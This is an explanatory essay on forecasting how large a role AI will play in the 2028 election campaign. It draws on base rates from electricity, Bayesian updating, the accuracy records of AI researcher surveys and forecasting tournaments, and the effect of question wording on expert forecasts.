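The best-known case is electricity, which the economic historian Paul David compared with computers in a 1990 paper. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to an article on History News Network. Yet *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* reports, from David's work, that by 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Giving each factory machine its own motor became the norm only in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first generating stations. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose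 Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, date the resulting jump in American manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War.

The delay arose because owners had to rearrange the building and the flow of work to benefit fully from electric motors. A steam-powered factory had several floors built around one huge engine, which drove every machine through belts running at the same speed. A campaign that used AI only to draft emails faster would be like a factory that replaced its steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the belts.

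Social media spread much faster, and Facebook was four years old when Obama won in 2008. But it never took over most of a campaign's work, so it is a precedent only for quick adoption.

AI has also spread quickly among campaign professionals. Within about four years of ChatGPT's release, most of the political consultants surveyed were using it or similar tools every week, whereas electric lighting took more than 20 years to reach 3% of homes. The factory figure is a less favorable comparison, because it measures the share of the work that motors did, and Harari's "bigger role" also implies a share of the work.

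If AI in campaigns followed the timetable of factory motors, with 2022 corresponding to 1881, it would do less than 5% of the work in 2041 and wouldn't do most of it until the 2060s. The 2028 election would correspond to 1887. That timetable is probably too slow, because chatbots run on phones and computers that people already own, and campaigns hire most of their staff anew for each election, so they have no established operation to rebuild. Three cases are also too few for a reliable base rate, especially since economists often choose electricity as an example because it spread so slowly.

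### Will AI spread at the old pace?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy and society over decades, because adoption has been slow and uncertain in past technological revolutions. They think the historical pace is a good guide. They divide AI progress into stages, which a review in the law journal Jotwell illustrates with legal work. Creating a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion. A company can release a new model every few months without making law firms change any faster.

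Their later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that many widely predicted dangers, including the use of AI to manipulate elections, have not materialised. It also mentions that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers. That example suggests that AI can spread quickly when individuals can adopt it on their own, so voters might take up political chatbots faster than campaigns reorganise around them.

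Critics doubt that earlier technologies are a suitable reference class. *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison. When machines replaced muscle power, people could still work with their brains, but it is unclear what they would do once machines replaced brain power too. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, emphasises how large the changes from superintelligent AI could be, and suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

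The motives of an essay's readers are no evidence about how fast AI will spread. The argument about brain power is more serious, but it is mainly about how much AI will eventually change, and even a very large change can take decades. To show that the change will be fast, the critics need a further premise, such as that AI will do much of the work of adapting organisations to itself. This is plausible for some tasks. Factory owners needed engineers to redesign their buildings, whereas AI can write the software that connects it to a campaign's list of voters. But AI can't make a campaign manager willing to give up control, and campaigns have less than two years left before the election. Narayanan and Kapoor have the better argument for 2028, but the critics' argument would matter much more for a milestone in 2045, because organisations would have had two decades to change.

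From these cases, one might give a new technology about a 10% chance of taking over most of a profession's work within six years. This is a rough judgement, and it would be hard to show that 5% or 15% is wrong.

### Revising the starting probability

Once a forecaster has a starting probability, Bayes' rule shows how far new evidence should move it. Suppose the forecast for 2028 starts at 10%, and evidence then appears that is three times as likely if the forecast is right as if it is wrong (for example, 60% versus 20%).

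Imagine 1,000 situations like this one. The forecast is right in 100 of them, and the evidence appears in 60 of those. It is wrong in the other 900, and the evidence appears in 180 of those. The evidence therefore appears in 240 situations, and the forecast is right in 60 of them, or 25%.

The calculation is shorter with odds, the chance that the forecast is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

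new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if right ÷ chance of the evidence if wrong)

A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying the odds by three gives 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is 25% again. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Evidence is diagnostic if this ratio is much greater or much less than one.

The table applies the rule to some possible evidence about the 2028 campaign. The probabilities are invented, and each row starts from 10%.

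| Evidence | Chance if the forecast is right | Chance if it is wrong | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most consultants use AI every week | 95% | 80% | 12% |
| Several campaigns let bots talk to voters without staff checking each reply | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| By the end of 2027, a leading campaign lets AI set its budget | 20% | 1% | 69% |
| By the end of 2027, no leading campaign has done so | 80% | 99% | 8% |

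The consultants' use of AI fits the forecast very well, but it hardly changes the probability because it would be likely even if the forecast were wrong. An AI in charge of the budget would be much stronger evidence, even though it probably won't happen by the end of 2027 whether or not the forecast is right. People often ask only whether the evidence fits the forecast and forget to ask how likely it would be if the forecast were wrong. The last row shows that the absence of an event is also evidence, though often weak. Anyone who would raise the forecast's probability to 69% on hearing that AI controlled a budget must lower it a little if the deadline passes without such news.

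One can multiply the likelihood ratios of several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent of each other, both assuming the forecast is right and assuming it is wrong. If each piece has a likelihood ratio of 3, one piece raises a probability of 10% to 25%, two independent pieces raise it to 50%, and three raise it to 75%. But if the second piece is a newspaper report about the first, it adds nothing and the probability stays at 25%.

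Many cases fall in between. Suppose one experiment finds that a chatbot persuades voters, and another team repeats it with a similar chatbot and similar volunteers. Given the first result, the second team was likely to succeed either way, with a probability of perhaps 90% if AI takes over campaigning and 75% if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore only 1.2, which raises the probability that AI takes over campaigning from 25% to about 29%. The second experiment makes the first finding more trustworthy, but it is only weak evidence that campaigns will hand over their work.

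A forecaster can also count evidence twice if it has already influenced the starting probability. The 1/3 from Laplace's rule came from starting the count when capable chatbots appeared. Raising that estimate because chatbots have become capable would use the same fact again.

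## How well have forecasts of AI progress done?

A starting probability taken from other technologies may need correcting if forecasts about AI have tended to err in one direction. The early ones were too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years after that deadline. The date when the theorem prediction came true is less clear, because it depends on which theorems count as important. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, but most people had never heard of it. The Riemann hypothesis is clearly important, and a mathematician working with an AI proved it in November 2026.

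Simon went further in 1965, writing that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Such predictions became famous partly because they were so wrong, so they aren't a fair sample. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a broader sample of 95 predictions made since 1950 that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of them put it 15 to 25 years ahead. The experts' dates looked much like everyone else's, and recent predictions looked much like older ones that had already failed.

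If forecasters had been closing in on a real date, the time between each forecast and its predicted date should have shrunk over the decades. Twenty years is also a convenient distance, near enough to interest people and far enough away that few will check. A more charitable explanation is that researchers kept discovering that the problem was harder than they had thought. Censoring also limits what the sample can prove. Human-level AI did not exist by 2012, so every forecast whose date had passed was wrong. This would have been true even if all the later dates were going to turn out right.

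### Two surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 the research project AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers about 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and writing Python code. For each task, the researchers estimated the number of years until AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do it. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to try, so these were forecasts of feasibility, not adoption.

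The research organisation Rethink Priorities scored the answers in February 2023. It judged that AI had done ten of the 32 tasks, while the median answers implied about nine, and calculated a Brier score of 0.21. It simplified the scoring by rounding each probability down to the nearest level the researchers had stated, or up to 10% if it was below 10%. Sorting the tasks by these rounded probabilities gives the following record.

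| Chance given | Tasks | Done by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6: making a video from a photograph, transcribing speech, writing Python, explaining its moves in a game, and answering two kinds of difficult question |
| 50% | 7 | 3: sorting long lists, grouping unfamiliar objects, and answering factual questions |
| 90% | 1 | 1: winning at poker |

AI did about as many of the tasks as the researchers had expected, but not the same ones. Most of the six surprises involve language or code. AI failed at four of the tasks that the researchers had given a 50% chance: StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. Rethink Priorities likewise found that AI had moved faster than expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

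Someone who knew only that 31% of the tasks would be done, and gave every task that probability, would have matched the researchers' score of 0.21. The evidence that the researchers knew something about which tasks would come first is weak. When Rethink Priorities randomly reassigned their forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, but that was a single shuffle. With the rounded probabilities, the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, and about one shuffle in nine scores at least as well as the researchers did.

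The score also depends on a few debatable judgements. After readers objected, Rethink Priorities changed its verdict on two tasks, which raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21. Readers also agreed in the comments that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could by then write a high school essay that would get a good mark, a task still listed as not done. Counting it as done would have raised the score to about 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%.

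There was no sign in 2023 that the researchers' forecasts were too slow or too fast overall. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times as soon.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with 738 respondents, and the new forecasts soon looked bad. A reader who had been scoring the same surveys pointed out that the respondents put several tasks about five years away that ChatGPT could do when it appeared that November. AI had clearly done at least one of the tasks before the survey came out. The reader concluded that the good result for 2016 had been luck. The reader rejected the explanation that progress was predictable until 2022 and then became unpredictable, because some of the tasks that made the 2016 forecasts look good were ones that ChatGPT had only just done.

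The criticism is fair, though a little too harsh. A task with an even chance of being achieved within five years has some chance of being achieved within six months. A single product was also responsible for several of the surprises, so they look more like one large error about how good language models were becoming than several separate errors. The mistake about the task that AI had already done is harder to excuse, because it shows that many respondents did not know what existing systems could do.

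### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Also in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast catastrophes up to 2100, and also many nearer events that could be used to check their accuracy. By September 2025, the Institute could score 38 of the questions, on subjects including AI, climate and nuclear weapons.

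The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups had underestimated AI on three standard tests: MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and QuaLITY (questions about long passages of text). The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI achieved by mid-2025. The last row covers a gold medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school pupils.

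| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9% | 21% |
| MMLU | 7% | 25% |
| QuaLITY | 20% | 44% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2% | 9% |

AI systems reached the gold medal standard in July 2025. The median expert had expected this in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035.

Four results with probabilities this low are strong evidence of an error in the forecasts, although the errors are not independent, because better language models contributed to all four results. The three test questions are especially informative because forecasters had to predict a score on a fixed date. These questions are resolved whether AI does well or badly, so the results can't be a selection of AI's successes. The Olympiad question could so far only have shown that progress was faster than forecast, because AI could win gold ten years before a forecast date of 2035 but could not yet be late.

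The tournament's organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. But the Institute found no significant relationship between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and how much long-run risk they saw, so the results gave no reason to put more trust in either the people who worried most about AI or those who worried least. With so few questions, many of them about other subjects, the analysis could easily have missed a modest relationship.

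### One year ahead: the AI Digest survey

OpenAI's change of framework spoiled the persuasion question in the AI Digest survey for 2025, but the survey covered much more than OpenAI's risk ratings. Epoch AI reports that 421 people took part, most of them recruited through the website's newsletter and posts on X. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey therefore shows how well people who already expected fast progress could predict the next 12 months.

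For five questions, forecasters predicted the best score on an AI test by the end of 2025. The starting scores below date from after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024.

| Test | What AI must do | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems (a score of 1 matches human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real problems in Python software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
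| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple office tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics problems with checkable answers | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, those for Cybench and OSWorld were too low, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Respondents expected a gain of 27 points on Cybench, but the actual gain was 47. Based on the written explanations, Epoch AI suspects that some respondents ignored the existing trend and thought the test sounded hard, while others expected companies to keep quiet about models that were good at hacking. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected scores to get close to the maximum because companies were intensely interested in the test, but scores didn't rise that far.

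Even these results are less certain than they look. Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld result as 66.3%, about six points from the forecast, but a later correction increased the error to about 13 points. The RE-Bench score came from a model that had attempted only five of the seven problems.

The survey also asked for a forecast of the combined annualised revenue (a year's revenue at the current rate) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave respondents a starting value of $4.7 billion, which was too low because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The low starting value explains only part of the error, since tripling the correct value still gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents also underestimated growth. Many expected revenue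 to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold.

By contrast, the respondents overestimated public concern. They expected the share of Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it rose to only 0.6%. Some expected job losses and worries about safety to push the figure above 5%. People who follow AI closely may overestimate how much everybody else thinks about it, which matters for a campaign forecast that depends on how voters react.

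The respondents' general views on AI again made little difference to their accuracy. Those who expected machines to outperform workers at everything by 2030 predicted higher test scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

At the end of 2025, the LEAP survey's panel made a bigger mistake about computer programming. LEAP asked for the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, so AI made five years of expected progress in weeks. The set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. One reader noted that when LEAP asked the question, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. If we count the problems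 that any of them had solved, the jump was from three to five.

### When would AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven problems. By the summer of 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. Between 18 August and 15 September that year, LEAP asked its panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the others by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the answers of 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The median expert gave 10% for 2027, 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040, and the other groups gave similar answers.

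If the median probability rises evenly between these figures from the end of 2030 to the end of 2040, it reaches 50% in mid-2038. But the experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave 81% or more for 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

Many panellists with high forecasts cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for the flow of fluids can break down. An expert with a low forecast cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Others thought AI could only recombine known techniques, or pointed out that people had solved just one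 of the seven problems in 25 years.

OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026, a year after the survey. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the equations can sometimes "blow up". According to Smithsonian Magazine, a group of AI agents produced the proof, and OpenAI checked it with Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of an argument.

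On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how closely one can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. He found the proof with the company's model Claude. In the announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he describes guiding the work to a promising approach, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

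The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was 17 million lines of Lean code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people had ever written. Nobody could read it all, but anyone with enough computing power could check it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes one such check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker found no errors. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic staff and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed every check.

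It looks as if the median expert gave a 10% chance to something that happened more than a year before the deadline. Whether the forecast counts as wrong depends on the resolution criteria, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) prints in full. The question resolves "yes" if the Clay Institute credibly reports that a solution was found by AI, or by people who testify that AI helped substantially. For the help to count as substantial, a majority of five expert mathematicians must agree that AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". If the Clay Institute provides no credible reports, the question resolves "no".

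The condition about AI's help should be easy to meet, given Alpöge's account. The Clay Institute's role causes more difficulty. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) called the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance". It also said that getting from there to the required human understanding would be arduous, and defended the Institute's "unhurried" evaluation of solutions. The Institute has not awarded a prize. A lenient judge could treat the update as a credible report of a solution, while a strict one would wait for the Institute's formal verdict.

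That verdict can't come before the first deadline. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains the Clay Institute's rules in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. A solution from September 2026 therefore can't qualify before September 2028. For the Poincaré conjecture, the process took more than seven years. At that pace, the Clay Institute would not approve the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before 2033, and even the question for 2030 would resolve "no".

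The table shows how much this matters for the median expert's Brier scores.

| Deadline | Median forecast | Score if "yes" | Score if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Mayland had noticed the two-year rule and gave only 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2% was mainly a forecast of the Clay Institute's timetable, and on a strict reading it will score almost perfectly. Other panellists with low forecasts gave the same reason, but we can't tell how many of the 277 experts had read the rules. The median of 10% therefore combines doubts about AI's ability with doubts about the speed of the Clay Institute's process.

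The forecast for 2040 is better evidence of what the experts thought about AI, because 15 years is enough time to complete the paperwork. The median expert gave a 40% chance that AI would not have substantially helped to solve any of the six remaining problems by then. AI had helped to solve two of them within 15 months.

Other forecasts also predicted this achievement too late, and their criteria don't depend on the Clay Institute. In late 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers when AI would be able to solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median answer gave a 50% chance by around 2050. The survey used the 2016 survey's definition of feasibility, which ignores prizes and publication, and AI met it about 25 years early. Mowshowitz reports that the Metaculus community's estimate for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis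 was still in the 2040s in July 2026, and about 2035 just before the announcement. He adds that many users rarely update their forecasts, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026.

AI was no better at predicting this. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave the proof a 0.05% chance of appearing within 40 days and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Hassabis, who had an obvious interest in sounding optimistic, was much closer. However, his 18 months ran out shortly before the solution was announced, and the announcement came from a rival company.

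A stricter version of the question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), is still open. It requires AI to work alone and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. At one point, the median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't qualify, because Alpöge worked on it too. The Navier–Stokes proof might qualify once a journal has published it, depending on how much OpenAI's staff guided the agents.

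The news may have made some forecasters overreact. Mowshowitz quotes a report that prediction markets raised the chance of someone settling P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50% within a week. He thought 5% had been too low but that the jump was an overreaction. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is good evidence that AI can solve very hard problems, but nobody knows how much harder P versus NP is.

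### What the pattern supports

Since 2022, forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on tests whose answers a person or computer can check, including school mathematics, hacking contests, programming problems and formal proofs. One likely reason is that AI companies can train their models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, so progress can be fast once they decide to try. But checkable answers are not enough, since the researchers of 2016 were too optimistic about StarCraft and Angry Birds, where it is easy to see who has won. Forecasters may have underestimated progress mainly on the tasks that companies chose to work on. If so, they need to predict companies' priorities as well as what AI could do.

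There is much less evidence on how well people forecast AI's effects in the world. Forecasters underestimated the companies' revenue and overestimated public concern, but neither is a close measure of the share of a profession's work that AI does. In the LEAP survey that covered the Millennium problems, experts also forecast how much of America's electricity AI would use in 2027 (the median was 4%) and what share of the sales of newly approved drugs would come from drugs that AI had discovered (1.6%). Nobody can score these forecasts yet.

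So far, that set of questions has produced only one result, the one that arrived early, which shows how censoring distorts the record. The Olympiad medal and the Riemann hypothesis may stand out partly because breakthroughs that haven't happened yet aren't reported. That can't explain why progress also outpaced the forecasts on MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY, because those questions had fixed dates. The same was true of two of the five tests in the AI Digest survey, but not of the other three. Censoring probably exaggerates how much forecasters underestimated the pace of progress, but it doesn't account for all of the error.

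Moving every new forecast earlier by a fixed number of years would be a risky way to correct for this. The scored forecasts cover only a few years, and a single wave of progress in language models affected most of the results. Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Those who answered the AI Digest survey at the end of 2024 knew how fast progress had been over the previous two years, and their median forecasts were too high on one test and almost exactly right on two others.

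Shifting experts' forecasts earlier makes most sense for the parts of a milestone that someone can test quickly. For the 2028 election, these include writing messages and testing them on voters, and a forecaster who relies on an expert survey might reasonably expect AI to master them somewhat sooner than the experts do. The record of past forecasts doesn't justify the same adjustment to the date when a campaign manager lets AI choose the target states.

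## Whose forecast should count, and does the wording of the question change the answer?

Anyone adjusting an expert forecast first needs to know exactly which question the experts answered. The two dates that Sarma and colleagues quoted, 2047 and 2116, come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked one group when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another group when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The answers implied a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations.

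Sarma and colleagues describe the second milestone as also depending on economic deployment, which would explain the gap. But both questions included instructions to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

Read that way, the date for all occupations should not be later than the date for all tasks, let alone 69 years later. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, including the task of coordinating the others, so machines that can do every task can also do surgery. Some tasks belong to no occupation, so all occupations could become automatable a little before all tasks do.

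Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, which also exceeded 60 years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys. They point to two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job first may well lead respondents to give a later date.

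### Asking for a year or for a probability

The form of the answer also affects the forecast. Half the respondents saw fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and named the year in which the chance would reach each one. The other half saw fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. Respondents who named years gave much earlier forecasts than those who gave probabilities, although a consistent person would describe the same probability curve either way.

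| What the 2023 respondents estimated | Years from 2023 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, naming the year of a 50% chance | 17 | 2040 |
| All tasks, giving probabilities for fixed years | 34 | 2057 |
| All tasks, both forms combined | 24 | 2047 |
| Human level in their own field, projected from progress so far | 19 | 2042 |
| All occupations, both forms combined | 93 | 2116 |

A journalist could accurately quote 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116 from this survey. A reader who sees a single year in a headline therefore needs to know whether the question was about tasks or jobs, and whether respondents gave a year or a probability. That second difference alone changed the forecast date for all tasks by 17 years.

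Changes over time are more trustworthy, provided the wording stays the same. The combined date for all tasks fell from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. Even the more cautious half of the 2023 respondents, who gave probabilities for fixed years, expected a shorter wait than the whole sample had in 2022.

The same effect may have influenced LEAP's results. LEAP asked for years when it asked about AGI, which would tend to make the dates early. For the Millennium Prize problems, it asked for probabilities by 2027, 2030 and 2040, which would tend to make the probabilities low, so wording might explain a little of the panel's caution there. Forecasts of the 2028 election also have a fixed date, so a forecaster can check for this effect by also asking in which election the chance of AI playing the bigger role will first reach 50%. Someone who answers "2032" but gives only a 20% chance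 for 2032 has been inconsistent and has to change one answer.

### How LEAP works

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly. Most surveys question a new sample each time, so a change in the average may only reflect a change in who replied. When the Forecasting Research Institute described the panel in 2025, the experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Twenty of those from industry worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The Institute reweights the public's answers to match the American population.

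The Forecasting Research Institute plans monthly survey waves until 2028, though it completed only eight in the first 11 months. Each wave has a theme, such as robotics or the economy. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the ninth, covers catastrophes and cybercrime. Panellists also explain their forecasts in writing, which helps to show whether people who disagree about a date disagree about the technology or about other factors.

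No outside source could settle some of the questions, so the panellists forecast what the panel itself will later say. One such question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The Institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

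The question asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. Their answers were therefore predicted vote shares, not probabilities. A candidate whom pollsters expect to get 53% of the vote, for example, may be almost certain to win. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the problem, and a writer known as titotal worked out the consequences.

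Two experts can give almost the same answer even if one thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as the other does. Suppose the first gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share of the panel choosing "rapid" is then 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or 22.5%. The second gives rapid progress a 30% chance, but expects only 70% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 2%, or 22.4%.

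The Institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction can't fix the answers themselves, though, because the question ran to more than three pages and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Asking for the "best match" was also a problem. Even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, and someone who expected less than that still had to choose one of the three scenarios.

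The Institute defended asking about the panel by saying that it can later score such forecasts, but not a private opinion about whether progress was "rapid". That is a good reason to ask about the panel, but not to leave out the direct question. Titotal suggested asking both, and pointed out that this was one question of 18 and that the mistake did not overturn the report's main findings.

### What each group expects

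The leaders of AI companies expect the fastest progress. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, saying in August 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts predicted much slower progress than such statements did.

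The table compares the other three groups. The first row and the last two come from the Forecasting Research Institute, and the second comes from Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. ForecastBench tests how well AI systems forecast. The impact scores use Nate Silver's scale, on which 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, 8 a "technology of the century" such as electricity, and 9 a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture.

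| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Median year for AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| Expected impact of AI by 2040, asked in summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| The same, asked in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

Experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of AI's impact in those nine months, and superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much. The public's estimates hardly changed on average. But most individual answers changed little in any direction, with 74% of participants staying within one point of their earlier answer. Of the rest, 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a point.

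Good forecasters can't predict which way new evidence will move their forecasts, so a long run of revisions in the same direction would suggest that the forecasters making them react too slowly. The researchers' record is too short to show such a run. Their date for machines doing every task moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022, then fell by 13 years in a single revision.

The experts' forecasts differed little by profession. The Institute made 408 comparisons between the four kinds of expert, and 32 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. The groups were too small to reveal modest differences. Still, the people from industry gave much the same forecasts as the economists, so working in AI does not by itself explain why the companies' leaders expect so much more.

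### What each group knows, and what it stands to gain

Company leaders see unreleased models and decide what their companies will work on next, which is valuable if progress depends on those choices. But they also have to attract investors and staff, and predicting imminent AGI helps with both. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results and concluded that the leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. He thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while experts did somewhat better.

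Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, chose which predictions to compare, and leaders' remarks are often vague enough to score generously. The remarks that came true were also mostly about what AI can do. In May 2025, Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Todd agrees that no large effect on employment has appeared. The forecast runs until 2030, so it could still come true, but the leaders' record of predicting technology is no evidence for it.

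AI researchers understand the methods and know which problems those methods have failed to solve. But Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical influences on progress. Survey respondents also have little to lose by being wrong, and these respondents spent only part of a short questionnaire on each milestone.

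Superforecasters are used to working with base rates and reading the resolution criteria, as Dan Mayland did when he spotted the two-year rule for the Millennium Prize. Their reputation depends on accuracy, but they earned it on questions that resolved fairly soon. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) considers them an imperfect fit for long-term questions. A habit of expecting things to stay roughly as they are helps over six months but can be a serious handicap over 20 years.

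The public knows the least about AI, so a survey of voters is poor evidence about when a chatbot will be able to argue well. But a forecast about AI in an election is partly a forecast of how the public will react, and the survey is much better evidence about whether people would tolerate such a chatbot.

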